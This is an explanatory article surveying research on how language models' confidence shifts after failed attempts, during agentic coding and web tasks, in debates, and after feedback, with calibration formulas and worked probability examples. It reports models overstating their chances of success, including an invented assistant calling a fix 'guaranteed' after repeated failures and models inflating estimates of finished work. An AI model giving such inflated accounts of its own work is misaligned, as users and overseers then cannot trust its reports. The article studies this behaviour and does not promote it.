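# How language models' confidence changes after repeated failed attempts

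## What is a model's confidence, and how should failure change it?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, and so are coding agents, which work in many steps, running code and reading the results. When a model answers a question or proposes a fix, it usually conveys some degree of certainty, in its wording or as a number. Users and researchers have reported that this certainty can rise as attempts fail, so that a model sounds surer on its fourth failed attempt than on its first. Others have observed the opposite. How to interpret these reports depends largely on what "surer" means and on what a sensible person would conclude from several failures in a row.

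In an invented example, a programmer tells an assistant that her booking page shows every appointment one day early. The assistant blames the conversion between time zones, rewrites a line and says this "should probably fix it". The dates are still wrong. The assistant then writes that it has found the real cause, an old copy of the data in the browser, and that clearing it "will fix the problem". When that fails too, the assistant writes that the bug is "definitely" in the date picker, that the cause is "completely clear", and that the page "is guaranteed to work" after one more change. She makes the change, and the appointments still appear one day early.

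Nobody asked the assistant to give its confidence as a number, but it clearly rose. The programmer, having watched three attempts fail, will probably say it should have fallen. But the rise may have been justified. By the third attempt, two possible causes had been ruled out, and if there were only a few to begin with, the date picker was more likely to be the cause than the time zones had been. Whether this defence works depends on how we measure the assistant's confidence and what we think it was confident about.

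The assistant's only information about this conversation is its context, the text a model takes as input before it produces its next words. A turn is one message and the reply to it. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the context at turn t as all earlier messages and replies in order, followed by the newest message. At the third turn, the context therefore includes the assistant's two failed fixes, the firm sentences that announced them, and the programmer's two complaints. The complaints are failure feedback, which is information in the context that an attempt did not work. A failed software test is another example. Without failure feedback, a model that does not check its own work has no way to detect that anything went wrong.

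The assistant's manner also comes from post-training, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text in general and train it further to be an assistant. One common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), pushes the model towards replies that people prefer, or that a second model imitating those people's preferences rates highly.

### Four ways of taking the reading

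The easiest way to find out how confident a model is is to ask it. Its answer, called stated or verbalized confidence, can be a percentage, a label or a hedge. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow each answer to an arithmetic question with a line such as "61%" or "medium", and the figures matched its actual success rate moderately well even on kinds of problem outside the training set. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its own earlier answer and offers ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also lets models hedge in ordinary words and then converts the hedges into probabilities. Asking is popular because,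 according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), most deployed models do not expose the probabilities underlying their text, so outsiders have little else to go on.

A model's stated confidence can vary with the format in which it is asked for. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three formats in five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The numbers and labels had a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the numbers and choices were slightly negatively related. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, then passed on 26.8% of those questions. Under that scoring, answering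 is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so passing was inconsistent with a confidence of 90% or more. These models have at most 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and larger ones may be more consistent. Still, a move from 85 to 95 on such a scale is weak evidence by itself that a model's confidence has changed.

Sequence likelihood needs no question at all. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to each one. The usual formula takes the average of the logarithms of those probabilities and then undoes the logarithm:

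likelihood = exp( (1/n) × Σ log pᵢ )

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th. The result is a kind of average (the geometric mean) that does not shrink merely because an answer is long. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the likelihood is its cube root, about 0.71.

But such a number, as Lin and colleagues explain, reflects uncertainty about wording as much as about fact. A model can be quite sure of a claim and still give each of twenty ways of phrasing it a low probability. The number also depends heavily on what comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answers had an average likelihood of 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Their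 ranking by likelihood also changed, so no simple rescaling would undo the effect. Every retry has more text before it than the previous one, so a rise in likelihood from the first attempt to the third may be due in good part to the longer context.

A third measure has the model judge its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model a question and an answer it had proposed earlier, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability the model assigned to (A). They call this P(True). It avoids the trouble with phrasing because the probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave fairly trustworthy values when the prompt included worked examples. Without examples, the values were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%.

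The last measure, a hidden-state probe, uses a model's activations instead of its output. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model produces internally as it processes text, and the probe is a small classifier that uses them to estimate whether an answer is likely to be correct. To build one, a researcher collects a few hundred or a few thousand answers, marks each right or wrong, records the activations that went with it, and fits the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe can then estimate the probability that a new answer is correct. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes beat stated confidence in all three subject areas tested, so activations evidently contain some information about a model's chances that its stated confidence leaves out. Probes that read the activations after the model had solved the problem were mostly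 better calibrated than probes that read them before.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes for a slightly different task, predicting whether a model would give consistent answers if asked the same question repeatedly. They compared each probe, at the earliest layer where it began to work, with a crude classifier that used only the words of the question. In 12 of 24 cases, the probe did no better than the classifier at that layer, so it may have learned only that some questions are hard.

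Research on conversations mostly uses these four measures, but there are others. The most common of those is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. The four measures are not interchangeable. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) took all four from the same conversations and found that they moved in different directions.

### When is a confidence level right?

A single answer can't show that 80% was the wrong confidence, because one in five fixes given that confidence should fail. The test needs many answers. In the standard version, given by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. A model that passes at every level of confidence is perfectly calibrated.

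To put a figure on how far a model falls short, researchers sort its answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, often ten of them. Within each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right, and they average the gaps, giving bigger bins more weight. This is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × | accₖ − confₖ |

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, accₖ is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and confₖ is the average confidence in the bin. A value of zero means perfect calibration.

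Suppose an assistant proposes 100 fixes. It gives 60 of them 90% confidence each, and 42 of those (70%) work. It gives the other 40 fixes 50% confidence each, and 24 of those (60%) work. The gaps between confidence and success rate are 20 and 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16.

Overconfidence is a simpler measure, average confidence minus actual success rate. Here the average confidence is 74% and the success rate is 66%, so the assistant is overconfident by 8 percentage points. That is half the ECE, because the assistant's underconfidence about the second group cancels part of its overconfidence about the first. Real gaps can be much wider. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of solving a command-line task from its description alone, before starting it. The best of them, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one set of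 tasks, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, did so by 38. On a harder set, the figures were 15 and 41. The models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates the fixes that work from those that fail, which neither figure measures. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen fix that worked had higher confidence than a randomly chosen fix that failed, with ties counting half. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The assistant in the example scores about 0.55, so a programmer would gain very little by using its confidence to decide which fixes to double-check.

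A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have no ability to discriminate between right and wrong answers. If the same assistant had attached 66% to every fix, its ECE would have been zero and its AUROC exactly 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues found something close to this in practice. On 842 questions, they compared stated confidence, mapped onto a probability scale, with the agreement among ten repeated answers. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, because it stayed close to the overall success rate of 28%. But agreement did twice as well on a related measure of how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

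All of these figures are computed over a set of answers, so the choice of set matters. If we pool first and fifth attempts, a model might look well calibrated overall even if it is underconfident on the first and overconfident on the fifth. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute ECE separately for each turn.

### Confidence in what?

Suppose the assistant had attached "90%" to its third reply. The programmer could read the number as the chance that this change is correct, or as the chance that the two of them will get the page working before they give up. She could also read it as an assessment of the work so far, meaning that the time-zone and browser fixes were sound steps and the work is nearly done. People don't separate these meanings in everyday talk, and models tend not to either ("we're very close now"). But they can differ widely. An assistant with a long list of ideas might give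 its current fix 30% and the whole job 90%.

Experiments differ in what they ask a model to be confident about. P(True) is about one answer that already exists. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), for "I know", which is the chance of answering a question correctly, judged before any particular answer is proposed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models repair real software in up to 70 steps and asked after every step how likely the model was to succeed before its steps ran out. After the model submitted its work, they asked a separate question about the result. A curve through the answers at each step therefore shows expected eventual success, and a rise in it should not be read as growing confidence in any one fix.

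A model's confidence can change for good reasons even when the question stays the same. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define P(IS), "probability that I succeed", as the chance that an agent built on a given model completes a task, given the information available at the time of the estimate. That information might be the task description, a half-finished attempt or a complete patch (a proposed change to the code). Estimates based on the description and on the patch concern the same event, but we would expect them to differ because the patch should provide more information.

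Failure feedback constrains confidence most in the backward-looking sense. The model doesn't have to predict whether the first two fixes repaired the page, because the programmer has already reported that they didn't. It may fairly say that a failed attempt ruled something out or repaired a different fault, but it can't justify rating those attempts more highly at what they were meant to do.

### What a failed attempt is evidence of

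That leaves the forward-looking senses, and here probability theory gives definite answers. They are less obvious than they look.

If a lost key has a 90% chance of being in a desk with ten drawers, all equally likely to hold it, each drawer starts with a 9% chance. Somebody opens the drawers one at a time and finds the first five empty. This removes 45 of the original 100 percentage points, leaving 9 for each of the five unopened drawers and 10 for the key being somewhere else, or 55 in total. The chance that the key is in the next drawer has therefore risen to 9/55, or 16%, while the chance that it is in the desk at all has fallen to 45/55, or 82%. After nine empty drawers, 9 points remain for the last drawer and 10 for elsewhere, so both chances are 9/19, or 47%.

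So as the failures pile up, the searcher should grow more hopeful about the next drawer and less hopeful about finding the key. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out the general case. With n drawers, a starting probability L₀ that the thing is in the desk, and i drawers found empty, the two kinds of hope are

chance that it is in the next drawer = L₀ / (n − i·L₀)

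chance that it is in the desk at all = (n − i)·L₀ / (n − i·L₀)

The first formula grows with i. The second shrinks, unless L₀ is exactly 1.

People are bad at judging how failure should change these probabilities. The three psychologists gave 61 students either a version with eight drawers and an 80% chance that the letter was in the desk, or an equivalent problem about waiting for a late bus. Thirty-five saw that the long-run hope must fall and 27 saw that the short-run hope must rise, but only 12 saw both, and none of those who had to supply the numbers got them right. Many treated one of the probabilities as a fixed property of the desk. "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" wrote one. A user's impression that a model has become too confident is therefore weak evidence that it has.

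The booking page example is much like the desk example. Suppose the assistant was 90% sure at the start that the bug was in one of three places, each equally likely. Then its first fix had a 30% chance of working, its second 43% and its third 75%. These increases are correct, even though every attempt so far had failed. If the assistant had been completely certain of its list, the chances would have gone from 33% to 50% to 100%, and "guaranteed" would have been a logical conclusion. The fault would then be in its initial certainty, which failures can't reduce until the list runs out.

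Suppose instead that there is no list of suspects. The assistant has some unknown success rate on problems like this one, and each attempt succeeds independently at that rate. Before the first attempt, every rate from 0 to 100% seems equally plausible, so the first attempt has a 1/2 chance of working. A failure makes low rates more plausible than high ones, so the second attempt has a 1/3 chance, the third 1/4, and after n failures the next attempt has a 1/(n + 2) chance. Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the general formula for this in the eighteenth century. Under these assumptions, every failure should lower confidence in the next attempt, and the first few should lower it the most.

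If the assistant has ten attempts, the two cases start with nearly the same overall chance of success, 90% and 91%, and then diverge.

| Failures so far | Ten drawers: next one works | Ten drawers: any of the rest works | Unknown rate: next one works | Unknown rate: any of the rest works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 90% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 | 10% | 89% | 33% | 82% |
| 2 | 11% | 88% | 25% | 73% |
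| 5 | 16% | 82% | 14% | 45% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% | 9% | 9% |

Real debugging sits somewhere between the two. It is more like the drawer search when each attempt tests a separate idea and settles it for good. Models don't always work that way; an assistant may offer a lightly reworded version of a fix that has already failed. Falk and colleagues also cover this case, with a professor who forgets which drawers she has opened and picks afresh each time. For her, both kinds of hope fall. In the example with the key and ten drawers, the chance that her next pick succeeds falls from 9% to 8.4% after five failures and to 7.8% after nine. An attempt can also test the right idea badly, like searching the right drawer but missing the key under some papers. A failure then rules out less than it seems to, and hope for the next drawer rises more slowly.

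Let a be the chance, at the start, that at least one of the planned attempts will work, and let b be the chance, also at the start, that at least one of the attempts made so far would work. Once those have failed, the chance that one of the rest works is (a − b) / (1 − b), which is never larger than a, however the attempts relate to each other. In the key example, after five drawers have been searched, it is (0.90 − 0.45) / 0.55, the same 82% as before. So failure alone can never justify more confidence in eventual success. It can justify more confidence in the next attempt, but only up to (a − b) / (1 − b), because the next attempt can't be more likely to work than all the remaining attempts together.

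The ceiling on confidence in later attempts drops fastest when a model was very confident in its first. Suppose "should probably fix it" meant 80%, and the assistant was 95% sure it would eventually succeed. If the first fix fails, its confidence in eventual success must drop to 75%, and it should be no more than 75% confident in any later fix unless it learns something new.

A failed attempt often does reveal something new. A failed test, for example, may print an error message that identifies the faulty line, and the model can then reasonably be more confident about everything, including eventual success. A rise in expected success after a failure may therefore be sound reasoning in a single conversation. But other failures reveal bad news, and if the model's first estimates were calibrated, its average expected success over many failing tasks still has to fall. A rise in that average over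 several hundred conversations would be unsound if the model knew it was failing.

To call a rise in confidence in one conversation an error, one has to know what the number refers to, whether the context contained any sign of failure, how much each attempt ruled out, and what else the model learned from it. The last two are hard to establish from outside. The alternative is to run the model on many tasks, take those that reached, say, a fifth attempt, and compare the model's average confidence in that attempt with the share that succeeded. These tasks will be hard, since four attempts at each have already failed, and a calibrated model allows for that. If its confidence averages 47% and 47% of the attempts succeed, that average is right, even if it was 9% on the first attempt. If its confidence averages 80% and 47% succeed, the model is overconfident by 33 points, even if its confidence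 started at 95% and fell.

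## Does confidence rise when nobody tells the model it is failing?

Without failure feedback, some models grow more confident on some tasks. Claude Sonnet models grew surer of eventual success as they worked through coding tasks, and nine of ten models grew surer of winning a debate as it went on. A version of Google's Gemini misread nearly every drawing in a guessing game, then raised its estimate of its own score by more than 40%. But in another coding study, confidence ratings made partway through the work fell steeply, as much on tasks that were going well as on those going badly.

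A model that isn't told whether it has failed still gets some evidence about how it is doing. A coding agent can run the program and read the error messages, and an agent searching the web can see that a search turned up nothing useful. We can still work out how the model's confidence should behave on average. Suppose an agent will solve 60 of 100 tasks and starts by giving each one a 60% chance. If it is 90% sure of those 60 halfway through, its confidence on the other 40 must have fallen to 15% for its average to stay right. A calibrated agent's average over all tasks stays at 60% from the first step to the last, because rises on some tasks have to balance falls on others. If the agent started too high, at 80%, its average should drift down as evidence comes in. A rise in that average would be a mistake, even if some of the rises on individual tasks were reasonable.

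### Agents that rate themselves as they work

Barkan and colleagues came closest to testing this when they asked coding agents for a confidence estimate after every step. They used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real faults in software projects, and ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. (GPT-5.1 counts twice because it ran both with and without extended reasoning.) The official tests ran only after the agent had submitted its fix, so it gave all its estimates without knowing the result. The researchers also told the agents that they would be evaluated on the accuracy of their estimates, not on their repairs.

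All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents got to know each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

Early in a task, the Sonnet models' confidence rose faster when they were going to succeed than when they were going to fail, so their AUROC improved. Later, confidence kept rising slowly on the failing tasks but had little room left to rise on the successful ones, and AUROC ended below where it had started. A calibrated agent's confidence would have fallen on the failing tasks, but these models' confidence rose slightly on average. Most of the OpenAI models, by contrast, got better at telling the two groups apart as they went. In a separate experiment that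 did report each failure, the Sonnet models lowered their estimates, so they are able to revise downwards.

When an agent submitted its fix early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to all the later steps. The rise therefore can't be explained by an unusual set of tasks still running at step 50. But the later averages contain more and more estimates from agents that had just completed a fix. Also, "failing" here only means that the final fix didn't pass the tests. An agent on such a task may have made six bad attempts or a single plausible one, so the curves don't show how confidence changes from one failed attempt to the next.

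Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Last Step Matters*, that the confidence of agents doing web research moved in the right direction. They had five open-weight models, the largest with a trillion parameters, answer difficult questions using a search engine and a tool for reading pages. Each agent gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step. The final score was on average 15 points above the mean for the first 70% of the run when the answer was right, and 6 points below it when the answer was wrong. Like the Sonnet models, these agents rated themselves and had nobody to tell them they were failing.

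One of their examples is a series of failed attempts. The agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its first three searches led nowhere, and its confidence fell from 70% to 65% and then 60%. It was down to 55% when it combined the clues in a fourth search, which gave it a lead. When it opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, its confidence jumped to 85%. Two steps later it was at 95%, and its answer was correct. The agent behaved as one would want, but this is a single run chosen to illustrate a point.

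The scores separated right answers from wrong ones much better at the end of a run, with an average AUROC of 0.85, than halfway through, when the AUROC was no higher than 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this to the agents' habit of changing direction. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average was 8.5 per run. An agent's 55% confidence in a line of search it is about to abandon is poor evidence about its final answer, and may not have been meant as a forecast of that answer.

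Long runs often fail, so the length of a run can itself be a warning. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household chores, text adventures and online shopping. A crude predictor that used only the step number and output length separated steps in successful runs from steps in failing ones with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.86. The model's stated confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.58, which is close to guessing, partly because the model often gave no usable number. In one test on the shopping tasks, it followed the requested format only 8% of the time, and the analysis counted every missing number as 50%. Training that rewarded accurate forecasts raised the AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.85, so the poor scores don't reflect a fixed limit of small models.

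### Looking back on a finished task

People usually have some idea how they did on a hard quiz they have just taken. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots do too, by asking people and models to predict their scores before a task and estimate them again afterwards.

The best-known of their tasks is a sketch-guessing game similar to Pictionary. Each player first saw five practice drawings and learned the right answers, then predicted how many of the next 20 they would get. They guessed those 20 without being told the answers, then estimated how many they had got right. There were 164 human players, and ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played 30 times. Two later tasks used the same procedure with two-choice questions, one on general trivia and the other on life at an unnamed university.

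| Task | Player | Predicted before | Actual score | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
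| 30 university questions | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

In the sketch game, Gemini recognised fewer than one drawing in 20, then reported that it had done better than it had predicted. ChatGPT-4 played as well as the people did, but its estimate of its own score rose by almost three drawings, while theirs fell slightly.

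The models' estimates rose in eight of the table's ten comparisons, but both of ChatGPT-4o's rises were smaller than a quarter of a question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise on the trivia made its estimate more accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates fell both times, towards its true score. Bittel writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University article about the research, that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards, but Haiku is a clear exception. People also didn't always adjust well. On the trivia, their average prediction was nearly right, but afterwards they estimated a lower score than they could have expected from tossing a coin.

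In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast interview, Oppenheimer says doing a task helps people more than models because people can draw on how the task felt. Someone who had no idea what the third drawing was, but found the seventeenth easy, can use that when estimating their score. He thinks chatbots lack this sense of difficulty.

That may be too strong, at least for individual drawings. Players also rated their confidence in each guess, and Gemini's ratings had an AUROC of 0.74, not far below the 0.79 for people. Gemini's figure is uncertain because it had so few correct guesses, but it suggests that the model had some discrimination and could tell its better guesses from its worse ones. It still had almost no calibration, since it was wildly wrong about how many guesses were right.

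### Debates with no verdict

The most widely quoted evidence for rising confidence comes from debates. A debate round differs from a failed attempt because nobody has lost after the first round, and a debater may well be ahead. However, the correct average confidence in a debate is known. If one side has a 70% chance of winning, the other has 30%, so the debaters' average confidence should be 50% after every round.

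In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) set up 60 debates among ten models on six policy questions, such as whether large economies should share a carbon market. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model that wrote it placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chances of winning. The average bet was 72.9 after the openings, 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 after the closings. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning.

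We can't tell which debaters were wrong. The researchers tried a jury of six AI judges, but it was unanimous in only 38% of debates and favoured the opposition in 72%, so they based their main findings on the arithmetic instead. The arithmetic shows that the models as a group were overconfident by 23 points at the start and 33 points at the end.

The design probably encouraged this. Each model bet right after writing its own speech and before seeing its opponent's speech for that round, so the last thing in its context was its own strongest argument. The rebuttal had to include sections headed "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win", and the closing speech had to end with a clear reason to vote for the speaker's side. A sensible debater would still have assumed that the opponent was writing something equally persuasive. But a model that has just explained why it will win is in a different position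 from an agent looking back over a failed repair.

The researchers also had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally competent. Average confidence still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. In another version, they also told the model that it had exactly a 50% chance of winning. Average confidence then started at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%, even though the prompt had given the models the correct probability.

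The results for individual models make this number less striking. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, a model from Alibaba, started at 36% and 43% and rose by about 18 points each. They account for half of the average rise, and more than half of their combined increase brought them closer to the correct 50%. The other eight models rose from an average of 52.6% to 56.9%. Two of these, OpenAI's o3-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, finished where they had started, at about 50%. So some upward drift remains when the model knows the odds, but it is modest.

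Two debaters can both be right to become more confident if they are trying to find the truth rather than beat each other. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models argued about causal reasoning questions that had right answers, and they were usually much surer of the answer they finally agreed on. As in the policy debates, a model that stuck to its answer under criticism didn't lower its confidence. But in 577 cases, the discussion corrected a wrong first answer that the model had given with more than 90% confidence.

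### When a separate model does the rating

The strongest evidence against a general rise comes from Kaddour and colleagues. They tested three models, all at the frontier when the paper appeared in February 2026, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. One agent worked on each task, and a separate rater, an agent built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. Raters could read files but couldn't run the tests. Some saw only the task, some also saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the working agent's steps, and others saw the finished patch.

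| What the rater saw | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task, before any work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| First quarter of the work | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| First half | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| First three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| The finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

On average, the confidence ratings made during the work fell for all three models, and Claude Opus 4.5's ended up 10 points below its true success rate. The paper opens with a task on which the rating instead rose, from 72% before the work to 78% during it and 92% for a patch that turned out to be wrong.

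All three had started much too high, so the fall made their average ratings more realistic. But the raters didn't know which tasks to be pessimistic about, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". They found that average ratings for successes and failures stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's ratings fell a little more on the tasks that succeeded, by 46 points, than on those that failed, by 38. Its individual ratings also became less informative, with AUROC dropping from 0.62 a quarter of the way through to 0.52 at three quarters, which is close to chance.

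Models were less confident about half-finished work, but their ratings of finished patches recovered most of that drop. GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished patches a 73% chance of working on average, although only 35% of them worked. The agents rating finished patches hadn't seen the earlier work, so the recovery wasn't one agent changing its mind. On the whole, ratings of finished patches were no higher than ratings made before work began. They were 3 points higher for GPT, 3 points lower for Claude, and 22 points lower for Gemini.

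### Asking for faults

Ordinary raters mostly looked for signs that a patch was right, so Kaddour and colleagues tried a second prompt that told the rater to look for problems, such as unusual inputs and gaps in the fix, before giving a probability. One patch that failed was a single line adding a missing identifier to a list in a library catalogue. An ordinary rater gave it an 85% chance of being right. The bug-finding rater found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of its output, and gave the patch 25%.

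Across the 100 tasks, this prompt lowered the average rating of finished patches to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. All three were still overconfident by at least 20 points. The share of failing tasks rated 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. The extra scrutiny raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

Subtracting 12 points from every rating would bring an overconfident rater closer to the truth without improving its judgement of individual patches. That is apparently all that happened with GPT, whose ratings fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on broken ones. A simple statistical correction to its ordinary ratings would have given much better calibration than the new prompt did. Gemini's ratings fell by 18 points on broken patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, which suggests that both models found real faults. But with only 22 successes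 for Gemini and 27 for Claude, neither difference was statistically significant.

Prasad and Nguyen found something similar in their debates. Confidence usually rose by 10 or 11 points, but it rose by only 3, from 67% to 70%, when the prompt told models to consider why the opponent could win as well as why they would win themselves. Telling a model that its opponent was highly skilled, when it was really facing a copy of itself, limited the rise to 6.7 points.

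### What could reconcile the results

The two coding studies had opposite results, and the most obvious difference between them is who did the rating. The Sonnet models judged their own work in progress, with all their earlier estimates still in the conversation, while Kaddour's raters had not seen the work before. The evidence that models favor their own work is weak, however. The web research agents also rated themselves, and their confidence fell when they were failing. Raters new to the work also overrated finished patches. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini rate their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks. Both rated GPT's patches higher, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19, and both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

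Whether the model can see a finished product probably matters more. A half-done repair comes with its error messages and dead ends, and a search that finds nobody has visibly failed. But an agent stops when its patch looks right, so the faults in a finished patch tend to be hard to see. In one of Kaddour's examples, the task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. A rater that saw only the task gave it a 45% chance of success, since the agent would have to know the exact name of an obscure setting. The rater that saw the patch found the logic sound and gave it 82%, but the patch failed. Seeing finished work would also help explain the rise after the sketch game, where a model looks back on 20 completed answers, and perhaps the late rises in the Sonnet models, whose averages included more and more completed fixes. It doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku became less confident after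 finishing its quizzes.

The wording of the question also affects confidence, and the evidence for this is better because the prompt experiments changed only the instructions. Asking for faults lowered the ratings of finished patches by 12 to 15 points, and asking debaters to consider losing removed most of the rise in their confidence. These effects are about as large as the rise in the original debates. The mid-task raters in Kaddour's study were told to look for signs of confusion, which may explain some of their loss of confidence, whereas the debaters had to explain why they would win. A ten-point rise or fall measured with only one wording could be due in large part to that wording.

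The remaining factor is the model itself, and differences are large even within a single family. Claude Sonnet models became more confident during coding tasks, Claude 3.5 Haiku became less confident after its quizzes, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost most of its confidence while reading half-finished work. OpenAI's GPT-4o became less overconfident as it coded, but it barely changed its estimates after a quiz in a study that calls it ChatGPT-4o. No study has tested the same models on all of these tasks, and none of those described here includes a closed model released after February 2026.

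## What happens to confidence when the model is told it was wrong?

After being told it has failed, a model usually states about the same confidence as before, or slightly less. Increases are less common, and the clearest ones come from models that have just replaced their own answer with someone else's. The assistant on the booking page, by contrast, was told about every failure and sounded more confident each time.

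To answer this question, researchers would need to give a model one hard task, report the failure after each attempt, and ask each time how likely the model was to succeed. None of the studies described here did all of this. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at the same question and explained the error after every wrong answer, but they measured confidence only on the first attempt. Other researchers tracked confidence after reported failures, but they either used a new task each time or disputed an answer only once.

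### A run of tasks, with the results reported

In an experiment separate from the one on SWE-Bench, Barkan and colleagues had each model play a software contractor. The model received nine offers, one at a time, each to write a short Python function. It earned $1 for code that passed all the tests and lost $1 for code that didn't. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether the code had passed. All of this stayed in its context during later offers.

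The researchers fixed the true chance of success at 50% by drawing half the tasks from 271 that all the models could solve and half from 193 that none could. They ran all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine contracts.

The instructions included a warning that some contracts were very hard and that accepting one and then failing was a sign of overconfidence. A model that used this advice should have lowered its estimates towards 50% as its failures accumulated. GPT-4.1's average estimate hardly changed, while those of Claude Sonnet 3.5, the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 fell somewhat. Every model's average estimate for the ninth contract was still above 50%.

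Sonnet 3.5's decisions changed more than its estimates did. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, the share a perfect forecaster would accept, and it had begun to make money. Its AUROC had not improved, so it was no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. It was just declining more contracts, and because its estimates had been better than chance from the start, those were more often ones it would have failed. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at nearly the same rate and roughly broke even.

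Barkan and colleagues could predict nearly all of the models' decisions from whether the stated confidence was above a certain threshold. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a contract is worth taking if the chance of success is over 50%. But the models were risk-averse and required higher confidence than that, which is why a modest fall in confidence led Sonnet 3.5 to turn down so many offers.

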